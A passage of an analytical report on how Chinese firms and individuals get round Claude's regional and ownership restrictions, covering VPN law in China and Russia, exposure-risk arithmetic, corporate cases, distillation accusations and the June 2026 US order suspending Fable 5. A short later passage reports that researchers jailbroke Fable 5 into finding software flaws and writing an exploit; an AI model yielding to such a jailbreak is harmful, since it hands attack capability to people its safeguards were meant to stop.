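| Someone returns under a new name and address after a personal ban | The ban and the block | *3Taps*, *Power Ventures* | Quite possibly |
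| Someone logs in to a stolen account | A password | *Nosal II* | Probably |

A large firm is more likely to receive a ban addressed to it by name. Anthropic's lawyers can write to its registered address, and after that the firm can't easily claim it didn't understand the terms. They have no such address for a student using a borrowed phone number and an invented name, unless an identity check has revealed who the student is.

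A firm that defeats a CFAA claim can still be liable for breach of contract. As the law firm Farella Braun + Martel pointed out in *hiQ's Groundbreaking Injunction Against LinkedIn Reaffirmed*, the court left other kinds of claim open. LinkedIn later won a ruling that hiQ had breached its user agreement, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment.

### Chinese and Russian law

China can punish someone for using a VPN to reach Claude even without a law about AI. Rules from 1996 require computers in China to connect to foreign networks through state-licensed telecoms companies. Police in Guangdong used these rules to fine a man 1,000 yuan in December 2018, as Global Voices reported. The maximum fine for an individual is 15,000 yuan (about $2,100), according to an online guide, *Is VPN Legal in China?* (2026).

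The fines that police actually impose on ordinary users seem to be much smaller. Parete, in *No Scaling the Wall in Hubei*, describes two cases that police in Hubei province published in March 2026. One man paid 200 yuan ($27) for using TikTok and X, and another paid 500 yuan after ten officers raided his home. Police had previously focused on people who developed or sold VPNs and had largely tolerated private use. NTD's *Chinese Article Warns VPN Use Alone Can Trigger Punishment* also reports fines for merely connecting to a VPN, although NTD strongly opposes the Chinese government.

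Parete cites an estimate of up to 90 million VPN users in China. If that is right, police would have to fine 9,000 people a year to reach even one user in 10,000.

So the Financial Times' sources were probably right that an office in Singapore breaks no Chinese rule by using Claude, but engineers in China who use unlicensed VPNs do break one, even if the police rarely enforce it. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes card theft and getting round the firewall without authorisation as only potentially illegal, and other parts of the trade as possible breaches of the providers' terms.

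A large Chinese firm can avoid the VPN problem by renting an approved international line from a state telecoms company. This makes the connection lawful, though the firm still isn't eligible for Claude. The firm also has duties that a private user doesn't. If its programmers paste customers' records into a model hosted abroad, they may be breaking state rules on sending personal data out of China. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, warned in June that companies could no longer use the excuse that these rules are unclear.

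China also raised the fines for breaches of its Cybersecurity Law in January 2026. In the most serious cases, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the authorities can fine a business up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) and the person responsible up to 1 million yuan. They could hardly impose such a fine just for using Claude, but they might if a relay leaked a company's data and the damage was serious enough. The personal fine gives a manager good reason to refuse an engineer who wants to use a relay, because the engineer would get most of the benefit and the manager could have to pay the fine.

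Russian law sets higher fines for companies than for individuals who advertise a VPN. According to Meduza (2025), an individual faces a fine of 50,000 to 80,000 roubles and a company 200,000 to 500,000. bne IntelliNews' *Russian authorities crack down on VPN use* reports that Russia has not made it illegal to use a VPN. People who deliberately search for material that the state has labelled extremist face a fine of 3,000 to 5,000 roubles ($38 to $64), but an ordinary Claude user isn't doing that.

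A VPN can cause much more trouble for a Russian who is already a criminal suspect. Since 2025, courts have been able to treat using a VPN to commit a crime as an aggravating circumstance. Meduza's *Russian courts begin treating VPN use as aggravating circumstance in drug cases* (2026) reports the first two known examples. In one, a man who had used a VPN to find drugs online was sentenced to one year and eight months. Investigators have also begun to cite a suspect's VPN as a reason for detention before trial, according to CNews' *Наличие VPN стало доводом для отправки в СИЗО* (2026) ("Having a VPN has become an argument for pre-trial detention"). Neither practice makes it a crime to use Claude.

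Russia's 2017 law required VPN services to block banned sites for their users but exempted companies that needed unrestricted access for technical reasons, which has given those companies more freedom than individuals. They may lose that freedom under a plan, reported in Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026), to place corporate networks under the oversight of the FSB, the Russian security service.

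The Russian state is also trying to make VPNs more expensive. In spring 2026 the digital ministry wanted mobile operators to charge extra for more than 15 gigabytes of foreign traffic a month, and by October it was considering limits on home connections too, according to Meduza's *Russia still hasn’t found an effective way to curb VPNs*. Somebody who only chats with Claude would barely notice such a cap, because text uses very little data, but a programmer who sends large files with every request might notice it.

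### Auditors, customers and investors

A large firm also has to explain its actions to outsiders. If 5,000 employees each claim $20 a month for a Claude subscription, the firm spends $1.2 million a year on a service its staff aren't allowed to use, and an auditor could easily notice. The firm could tell employees to pay for it themselves, but many would refuse, and the firm would lose control over what they send to Claude.

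A large firm's customers may also object. A bank that hires a software company usually wants to know who can see its data. If the software company sends the bank's code through a relay, it may break its promise of confidentiality, even if the relay's operator never misuses the code. A student who sends an essay through the same relay has made no such promise.

Investors will want to know whether the product depends on a model that the company isn't allowed to use. A start-up with such a product could lose it overnight. A founder who hid that dependence while raising money might also face a fraud claim, which could be much worse than anything Anthropic would do over the original breach.

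A provider can also damage a large company's reputation by naming it publicly, while an individual using a VPN is unlikely to make the news. In February 2026 Anthropic publicly accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaking its terms and regional restrictions through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). In June it accused Alibaba of extracting Claude's capabilities through more than 28.8 million exchanges, according to a letter described in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). Alibaba rejected the allegations.

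It is hard to tell how much such accusations hurt the companies, because nobody seems to have measured the effect on their sales or funding. Chinese customers may not care what an American competitor thinks. The accusations probably matter more to a company that raises money in New York or buys American chips, because American officials and suppliers might become less willing to deal with it. The accusations also concerned distillation, a much more serious charge than letting staff use a programming assistant.

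### One user or five thousand

The costs fit into a simple formula:

expected cost = price + trouble + (probability of exposure × loss from exposure)

Suppose each user has a 0.1 percent chance of exposure every month, meaning that the provider, an official or a journalist finds out who is breaking the rule. If exposure costs a private user $50 in lost fees and a replacement phone number, the expected loss is 5 cents a month. For most people, the price and the trouble of setting up an account matter far more.

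If a firm has 5,000 users who each have the same 0.1 percent monthly chance of being found out, the firm is in trouble as soon as one of them is. For *n* users who each have a monthly chance *q*, the chance that none is found out is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one is found out is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. For 5,000 users, this is about 99.3 percent a month. It reaches 50 percent at only 693 users.

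A firm with 5,000 users does worse than 5,000 separate people only if one exposure harms the whole company, for instance because Anthropic closes all its accounts or a large customer leaves. Otherwise, the firm's size doesn't change the expected loss per user. On average, five of the 5,000 users are caught each month, and if each loses only $50, the expected loss is still 5 cents per user per month.

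The calculation assumes that every violation discovered is traced to the employer, but Anthropic might close an engineer's personal account without learning where the engineer works. The next table shows how much this assumption affects the result.

| Users in the firm | Every exposure traced to the firm | One in 10 traced | One in 100 traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% a month | 0.1% | 0.01% |
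| 500 | 39.4% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39.3% | 4.9% |

The calculation also assumes that users are exposed independently of one another, but colleagues who share an office connection, a payment card or a VPN are likely to be found out together. In the extreme case, where either all 5,000 are exposed or none is, the firm's monthly risk falls to 0.1 percent, the same as one person's, but the firm loses every account at once if it is exposed.

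A firm's accounts are unlikely to meet both assumptions, that Anthropic discovers them independently and that it can trace them to the firm. Corporate accounts are easy to trace, but Anthropic is likely to discover them together. Personal accounts that employees use from home are more independent, but harder to connect with the firm. The figure of 99.3 percent is therefore close to a worst case. However, the practice could also be exposed without Anthropic. Thousands of employees know about it, some will leave on bad terms, and the firm's financial records contain the reimbursement claims.

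A firm may break the rule despite a high expected cost if it gains enough by doing so. Suppose a firm with 5,000 employees would lose $5 million if an exposure were traced to it, and Claude is worth $200 a month more per employee than the best permitted alternative, net of price. The firm gains $1 million a month. If every exposure is traced to it, its expected loss in the first month is almost $5 million, and it should obey. If only one in 100 is traced, the expected loss is about $244,000, and a firm that cared only about money would break the rule. It would break even if about one in 22 were traced.

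These amounts are invented, and the true chance of exposure is unknown. Anthropic closes accounts in China so often that a user's monthly chance of losing one is probably well above 0.1 percent, but losing an account doesn't necessarily expose the user's employer. Still, the example suggests that a provider that wants to deter large firms should try to find out who its users work for, as well as where they are.

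### Firms with less to fear

Small firms behave much more like individuals. With ten users, the chance of exposure in the example is only 1 percent a month, even if every exposure leads back to the firm. A young company may also have no outside auditor and no well-known name to protect. The Beijing founder who lost access to Claude Code in April 2026 switched that weekend to OpenAI's Codex, another forbidden service, The Information reported.

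Some large firms also have little to fear from American law. A California court's judgment has little effect on a company with no American assets unless a court elsewhere agrees to enforce it. A company already on the Entity List has less standing to lose with American regulators. In the brush case, the penalty fell on the Californian seller, while its two Chinese customers were already on the list. By contrast, a European carmaker with an office in Shanghai has good reason to be careful, because its staff worldwide could lose access to Claude over what a few people in that office do.

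Large firms often have lawful alternatives that a person lacks. They can run an open-weight model on their own machines, negotiate with another supplier or build a tool themselves. Alibaba barred its employees from using Anthropic's tools from 10 July 2026 (Caixin, *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns*, 2026) and told them to use its own programming assistant, Qoder (TechRadar, *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code*, 2026). A freelance programmer can also use a Chinese model, but can't build one to suit the job. When a large firm stops using a forbidden model, it may be because it fears the consequences, or because it can replace the model more cheaply than a freelancer can.

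## What have large companies done when access was closed to them?

Large companies have responded less consistently than their legal risks would suggest. Two of China's biggest technology groups reportedly kept giving their engineers access to Claude, while American banks removed access for their staff in Hong Kong. Anthropic and the US government also accuse several Chinese AI developers of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale. Most of this evidence comes from leaks and accusations. Companies that quietly avoid a restricted model don't make the news, so we can't tell from the known cases how common compliance is.

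### Ant and ByteDance

Employees of Ant, the company behind the Alipay payment app, reached their corporate Claude accounts through an internal network that connects to Ant's Singapore entity, according to OODA Loop's summary of the Financial Times investigation. Such traffic would probably pass a location check, but the access breaks Anthropic's ownership rule.

The arrangement meant Ant's staff didn't need their own VPN or foreign bank card. But it was risky for Ant because the company owned the accounts. Anthropic could close all of them once it had traced them to Ant, and Ant would have struggled to blame a few engineers for disobeying company rules.

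ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, left engineers to open their own accounts, and in 2026 it began reimbursing the subscriptions, according to five of its employees.

When ByteDance reimburses an engineer for a personal Claude account, it gets the code the engineer writes with Claude, but the engineer is the one who breaches Anthropic's terms. The engineer accepts the consumer terms, disguises their location with a VPN and pays the bill. Anthropic sees a private customer and may have no record connecting the account with ByteDance. If Anthropic closes the account, that engineer has to find another while colleagues carry on working. If the Chinese police object to the VPN, the engineer is the person who used it.

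The company still bears some responsibility, because its financial records show that it knew what it was paying for. It also gives up some control, since an employer can decide who uses corporate accounts and close them when somebody leaves, but a departing engineer keeps a personal account and the old conversations in it. ByteDance's method therefore protects company secrets less well than Ant's, though it is better for keeping the company's name out of Anthropic's records.

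Five employees described the same scheme, which is fairly good evidence that it existed. Their accounts don't show how many engineers claimed the money or how senior the managers who approved it were. The evidence on Ant comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter. Neither company seems to have publicly confirmed or denied the findings.

Other Chinese companies bought Claude through a cloud provider. According to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports*, some used foreign subsidiaries with access to Microsoft's Azure. Such a subsidiary may have been renting servers from Microsoft for years before it bought access to Claude. Anthropic then has to rely partly on Microsoft to notice who owns the customer.

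Anthropic responded that it works with its partners to find and ban accounts that break its rules. It also described itself as the only leading AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled firms outside China, the Free Press Journal reported.

### Buying from OpenAI and Google instead

Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google have confirmed that they do supply Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*, which summarises another Financial Times investigation. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms that it accuses of ties to the Chinese military, but the list doesn't make these sales illegal.

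OpenAI told the newspaper, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access." It blocks direct access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. Google said its AI tools were available in Singapore and Hong Kong. It presumably meant its cloud products, since Hong Kong is not on the list of places where the Gemini API is available.

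A large Chinese group can therefore get advanced American models for its overseas staff without breaking anybody's rules. An Alibaba programmer in Singapore may be allowed to use OpenAI's models but not Anthropic's. OpenAI's location rule still excludes Alibaba's programmers in Hangzhou. This may explain why the reported workarounds at Ant and ByteDance served employees in China, or at least employees who had to connect through a VPN or a foreign office's network.

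The comparison also shows that some companies evade restrictions even when they have a permitted way to buy from an American supplier. Some of these firms could have moved work to a Singapore office and bought a permitted model for it, but they apparently thought that using Claude in their engineers' existing locations was worth a breach of contract.

### ByteDance's public product

ByteDance did obey Anthropic's ownership rule in one part of its business. Its Singapore-based unit Trae makes a programming tool for outside customers and had offered Claude as one of the tool's models. Trae removed Claude in November 2025, two months after Anthropic announced the rule. DIGITIMES's *Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled entities from accessing Claude models* attributes the removal to Anthropic's enforcement of the rule.

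ByteDance stopped selling Claude through Trae, but the following year it was reimbursing engineers for using the model. Anyone could check Trae's menu, so if Claude had stayed there, Anthropic could have proved the breach with a screenshot. Engineers' expense claims are much harder for outsiders to see. Keeping Claude in Trae would also have left customers dependent on a model that might disappear at any moment.

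### Alibaba bans Claude Code

Alibaba is the best-known Chinese company to have told its staff to stop using Claude, but it doesn't seem to have acted out of respect for Anthropic's rules. On 3 July 2026 Reuters reported, citing one person familiar with the order, that the company had banned Claude Code at work. AsiaOne's copy of the story, *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026), links the ban to the discovery a few days earlier that Claude Code contained a hidden check for Chinese users.

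Alibaba employees had to switch to Qoder, the company's own programming tool, and delete all Claude models, according to a report cited in The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*. Only Anthropic and its cloud partners normally have copies of the models, so employees were probably being told to remove them from the list of options in other software.

The security reason is believable because Claude Code can read files and run commands on a programmer's computer, and Anthropic had hidden a feature in it that looked for Chinese users. Companies on good terms with Anthropic worry about their data too. On 10 June Microsoft blocked its employees from using Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, over concerns about how long Anthropic kept data, according to FStech's *JP Morgan blocks Hong Kong staff from accessing Anthropic AI models*.

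Alibaba had other reasons to act. It sells Qoder, so any programmer who gives up Claude Code might switch to its product. Anthropic had accused it of distillation the month before, and a company accused of this would not want reporters to find Claude on its employees' laptops. No public evidence shows which reason mattered most.

Alibaba's ban on Claude Code in July 2026 is weak evidence that large firms comply with regional restrictions. The company would have had little reason to ban the tool if its employees had been following Anthropic's existing rules. The ban suggests that enough of them were using it to worry the security department, and that Alibaba had previously tolerated this or failed to stop it.

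### Banks in Hong Kong

The banks that withdrew Claude from their Hong Kong offices are better examples of compliance, because they gave up a useful tool over the wording of a contract. Goldman Sachs removed Claude from its Hong Kong bankers' approved tools in April 2026. JPMorgan Chase followed in June, taking Claude off the drop-down list of models available to its employees there, according to The Standard's *JPMorgan blocks Anthropic AI access for Hong Kong staff FT reports*.

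Anthropic's location rule restricted both banks, neither of which is Chinese-owned, but they could go on using Claude in supported countries. FStech cites sources who said that Goldman had strictly interpreted Anthropic's terms, which exclude Greater China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

The banks stopped using Claude in Hong Kong even though no technical barrier had kept their staff there from using it. International firms in the city had been reaching American models through their internal networks, on servers elsewhere, much as Ant reportedly did with its Singapore entity. Anthropic would have had trouble telling a JPMorgan analyst in Hong Kong from one in New York if both used the bank's American servers.

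The banks had already used Claude in Hong Kong for some time. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had never officially supported the city, and Goldman acted after consulting Anthropic, according to Now Finance's *加密貨幣交易所OKX禁駐港員工使用Claude* ("Cryptocurrency exchange OKX bars Hong Kong staff from using Claude"). Until then, the banks may have overlooked the restriction, assumed that a global licence covered every office, or expected nobody to object.

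Semafor's *JPMorgan restricts Anthropic in Hong Kong* attributes JPMorgan's decision to pressure from both Anthropic and the US government, whose order of 12 June had led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models. The order may have made the bank's lawyers more nervous, but it did not cover older Claude models, and Goldman had taken the same step two months before. The contract, which one of the Financial Times' sources blamed, better explains both banks' decisions.

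These accounts come from unnamed sources. Reuters could not immediately verify the report about JPMorgan, and both banks declined to comment for American Banker's *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude*.

Now Finance, citing Bloomberg, reports that in early August 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX stopped giving Claude to staff who were based in Hong Kong or travelling through China, after its corporate account was suspended. OKX acknowledged that some of its Hong Kong employees' use might not have fully complied with Anthropic's regional policy, and said it would send their requests to other suitable models. It has since got the account back.

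OKX is the clearest known example of a restriction changing a large firm's behaviour. Using Claude in one office seems to have put the whole company's account at risk, and OKX recovered the account after it stopped using Claude there. The reports don't reveal how Anthropic found out, or whether it made the new limits a condition of restoring access.

Compliance was probably not very expensive for any of these firms, since their Hong Kong staff could use other models, but it may still have put those staff at a disadvantage. The Financial Times, as quoted by Semafor, called JPMorgan's decision "a threat to Hong Kong's revival as an international financial centre", because banks increasingly rely on AI for programming. Theo Lau, a consultant, told American Banker that global banks may have to give up using the same AI everywhere and run some operations on models they can install locally. Doing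 so would be much more expensive than removing a model from the list available to staff.

### Meta's licence for Europe

Meta has restricted AI models by region without any means of cutting users off. In September 2024 it released Llama 3.2, a family of open-weight models. Its terms barred individuals domiciled in the European Union, and companies with their principal place of business there, from using the multimodal versions, which process images as well as text. Meta kept this exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025, and it covered the whole family because all the Llama 4 models Meta released were multimodal.

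Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Its terms made an exception for people who only use a product containing the model. A carmaker based in Munich could not build its own image-recognition system on Llama 4, but its employees could use an American company's image-recognition product built on it. An American carmaker with an office in Munich kept its rights, because the restriction depended on where a company had its main place of business.

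Meta would have to find out that a European company had used the files anyway before it could complain or sue. A company that sells software to other businesses would find the restriction hard to ignore, because careful customers ask for a list of the components and their licences. A small firm could use the model internally with little chance of discovery. Because such use is hard to detect, it is also hard to establish how many European firms obeyed.

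Meta may not have needed every European to obey the licence. If it mainly wanted to avoid responsibility under European law, the licence let it argue that it had not offered the models to Europeans, even if some used them anyway. A rule that people can ignore is much less useful to a provider that wants to stop distillation.

### The accusations of distillation

Anthropic accuses Chinese AI developers of distilling its models, not of using Claude for everyday programming, as ByteDance's engineers do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to distil their models into competing ones, even in supported countries.

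In its letter to US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, of a campaign that ran from 22 April to 5 June, Freifeld reported. The table also breaks down the figures Anthropic gave in February for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

| Accused developer | Accusation | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 | part of about 24,000 |
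| Moonshot | February 2026 | over 3.4 million | part of about 24,000 |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million | part of about 24,000 |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 |

MiniMax accounts for almost four fifths of the exchanges in the February accusation, and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three companies, for less than 1 percent. The alleged Alibaba campaign was larger than those three campaigns combined.

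Anthropic is well placed to count exchanges and fraudulent accounts on its own service, but outsiders can't test its claim about who controlled the accounts, because it published a summary rather than the underlying records. It said it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, based on technical data about the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that saw the same activity. It also said it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched data from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. If this is right, employees of both companies were involved.

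The alleged Alibaba campaign averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day over its 45 days, which a busy programmer could easily match, so the volume alone doesn't prove much. Anthropic's case depends on showing that the accounts acted together, on similar tasks, for the same organisation.

It is also uncertain how much the answers helped, because Anthropic can see which answers it sent but not how a developer used them. A company that collected 13 million answers might have trained its main model on all of them or on a small selection, or found that they made little difference.

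Anthropic also has an interest in the accusations. It competes with these companies and has long argued for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China. In its February statement, it used the campaigns to support that argument, saying that distillation on this scale requires such chips. This is a reason to want evidence from somebody else, though it doesn't make the accusations false.

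Some supporting evidence comes from OpenAI. According to The Next Web, in June 2026 it suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba because it suspected distillation, and reported them to the US government. OpenAI also competes with Alibaba, but it presumably wouldn't have given up paying customers that its own rules allowed without some reason for suspicion.

### How the accused companies responded

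DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly responded to the February accusation when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the letter. In a separate matter, Alibaba has asked an American court to remove it from the Pentagon's 1260H list, calling its inclusion "arbitrary and capricious".

Alibaba's shares fell 4.8 percent in Hong Kong after Anthropic's accusation became public, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Accused of AI Model Theft by Anthropic, Shares Drop* (2026). Investors may have been more worried about the US government than about Anthropic. The Pentagon had recently added Alibaba to its list, and the Senate was considering a blacklist for Chinese firms that illegally accessed American AI to build rival products.

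Kevin Wolf, a former US export official, told Osmonbekov that export controls don't currently cover distillation, because querying a model through an API doesn't count as exporting it.

The Chinese government has been more willing than the companies to answer accusations. In the summer of 2026, its commerce ministry flatly denied that Chinese firms had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry was responding to American accusations about Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released in July.

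The ministry has a point about distillation in general. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, which Anthropic acknowledges is legitimate. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and news organisations are also suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission. But neither point addresses the specific charge that Chinese firms used thousands of fake accounts to get round a ban.

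### What the US government has said

The White House took up the accusation on 23 April 2026. In a memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models, according to WYSU (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that he promised to share intelligence about them with American AI companies. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

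The White House memo shows that the administration believed the accusation and intended to act on it. By Anthropic's dates, the alleged Alibaba campaign began the day before this public warning and continued for six weeks after it.

Kratsios also argued that developers who rely on distillation should have little confidence in the resulting models, particularly as American companies get better at detecting and disrupting it. This is in some tension with the claim that distillation seriously threatens American companies, although a much cheaper copy can take customers from the original model without being as good.

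In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a much more specific joint advisory. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and lists the models each is accused of distilling. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train two generations of Kimi. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

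DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million helped convince investors in early 2025 that a Chinese company could build a leading model very cheaply. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, US intelligence agencies object in an advisory that this figure leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. The objection is reasonable if DeepSeek relied heavily on such data. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted would be a small part of a large training run, but the agencies allege that DeepSeek also distilled models from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

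The advisory carries more weight than a competitor's complaint, because the agencies can draw on intelligence that no company has. But it may not be fully independent, because Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical evidence with the authorities, and the agencies could partly be repeating what Anthropic told them. Still, the advisory doesn't just restate Anthropic's letter about Alibaba, since it accuses the company of distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, months before the campaign described in the letter.

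The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not claim that Beijing ordered them. CyberScoop describes the practice as tacitly encouraged, which is a somewhat stronger claim. An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web.

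The evidence makes it likely that people working for Chinese AI developers used Claude on a large scale through accounts they weren't entitled to. If they didn't, Anthropic, OpenAI and three government agencies must all be badly mistaken or dishonest. Claims about how far the developers' senior managers directed this, and how much it improved their models, remain allegations.

### Why some firms comply and others don't

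Chinese ownership doesn't fully explain the difference. Trae dropped Claude and Ant kept it, though both belong to Chinese groups. The banks had also used Claude where Anthropic didn't allow it.

A better explanation is that firms obey when they have legitimate access to lose. JPMorgan and Goldman could keep Claude for most of their staff if they gave it up in Hong Kong. OKX recovered its account after cutting off some of its employees. Ant could not get access by complying, because Anthropic's ownership rule made it ineligible everywhere. If caught, it would lose only access it wasn't supposed to have and some of its reputation.

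The ownership rule therefore gives Anthropic less influence over the firms it covers. OpenAI's policy is more permissive, so when it suspects that a Chinese group is misbehaving, it can threaten a legitimate customer with losing access. But this influence is limited. The users linked to Alibaba had permitted access to OpenAI's models, and according to OpenAI they risked losing it anyway.

ByteDance removed Claude from a product that anyone could inspect but paid for it where few outsiders would look. Leaving the breach to employees suits a company that wants to benefit from a forbidden model but has a reputation to protect.

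The quality of the alternatives seems to affect compliance less than one might expect. ByteDance develops its own AI models and programming tool, but its engineers still wanted Claude. Alibaba apparently needed a formal order to move its programmers to Qoder. A good substitute makes it easier for a company to comply, but managers still have to care enough to make their staff switch.

A developer that wants to distil Claude has the least reason to comply with Anthropic's regional restrictions. No leading American provider will sell permission to train a rival model, so even an eligible company would have to break the rules to do it. The developer also stands to gain much more than a few hours of an engineer's time. So far the restrictions have worked best on banks, which were unlikely to build a competitor to Claude.

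## What happens when a government orders the restriction?

Anthropic can decide how many mistakes to tolerate when it enforces its own regional rules, but a government order takes away that choice because the company can face penalties for each person it wrongly lets in. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models. Within hours the company had cut off everyone, including Americans.

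### From order to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using such models to find and fix security flaws.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received an order from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed a government licence to give foreigners access. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to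 Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that he threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply. The order did not apply to permanent residents, so a German engineer in San Francisco could use Fable 5 with a green card but not with only a work visa.

Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night. Its older models stayed available, to foreigners as well.

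On 26 June Lutnick partly relented, letting Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on a list, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list contained more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. On 30 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back the next day.

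| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | the general public | a small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | no customers | no customers |
| 26 to 30 June | no customers | listed US organisations and their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | the general public | a set of US organisations, with others under discussion |

Anthropic was still consulting the government about which other partners should get Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence to supply them.

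### Why did Americans lose access too?

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic had been asking some users for identity documents since April but had never checked most of them.

Even if Anthropic had had more time, the order gave it a strong reason to refuse anyone it was unsure about, because wrongly refusing an American would lose it some business, while wrongly admitting a foreigner would break the law. Suppose it had checked the passports of a million foreign users and wrongly admitted one in every 1,000. At the maximum civil penalty of $374,474 each, those 1,000 violations could have cost it about $374 million. The number of users and the error rate are invented, but they show why a check that is right 99.9 percent of the time might not reassure the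 company's lawyers.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called compliance "completely impossible" for Anthropic because of the rule on foreigners inside the country. That was probably true on the Friday evening, but less convincing for the following two weeks. Anthropic could have reopened Fable 5 to people who showed an American passport, or to companies that could vouch for their staff. This would have been slow and expensive, and Anthropic's own foreign engineers would still have been unable to work on the models. The company also hoped to get the order lifted soon.

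Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It gave American businesses that lost Fable 5 a reason to complain to Washington, which they wouldn't have had if only foreigners had lost access. There is no direct evidence that this influenced Anthropic.

The exemption of 26 June was much easier to apply. Anthropic knows which organisation holds a business account, so it could compare its customers with the list. Nobody had to check the nationality of those organisations' employees, because the exemption covered foreign employees too. The government in effect trusted each organisation to control who used the model.

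A list of this kind doesn't help ordinary users, since the government can't vet millions of people by name. It also gives officials wide discretion. Semafor reported that the US had been concerned about Anthropic giving Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. Foreign companies that wanted to be on the list had no published criteria to meet, and European officials were frustrated that their access depended on decisions in Washington.

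### Was there a good security reason?

The government had some reason to worry. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

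David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused its request to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). Lutnick warned in the letter that the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

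Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed nothing special. When it tested other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

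Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted its product back. But if the results are right, Chinese intelligence could have got the abilities described in Amazon's report without Fable 5, because a Chinese model already had them. The government's best reply is that the jailbreak exposed a weakness in the safeguards, and that somebody might soon find a broader jailbreak that unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do. Anthropic said that such universal jailbreaks will probably appear eventually. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how soon that would happen, and the government has not published evidence that would settle the question.

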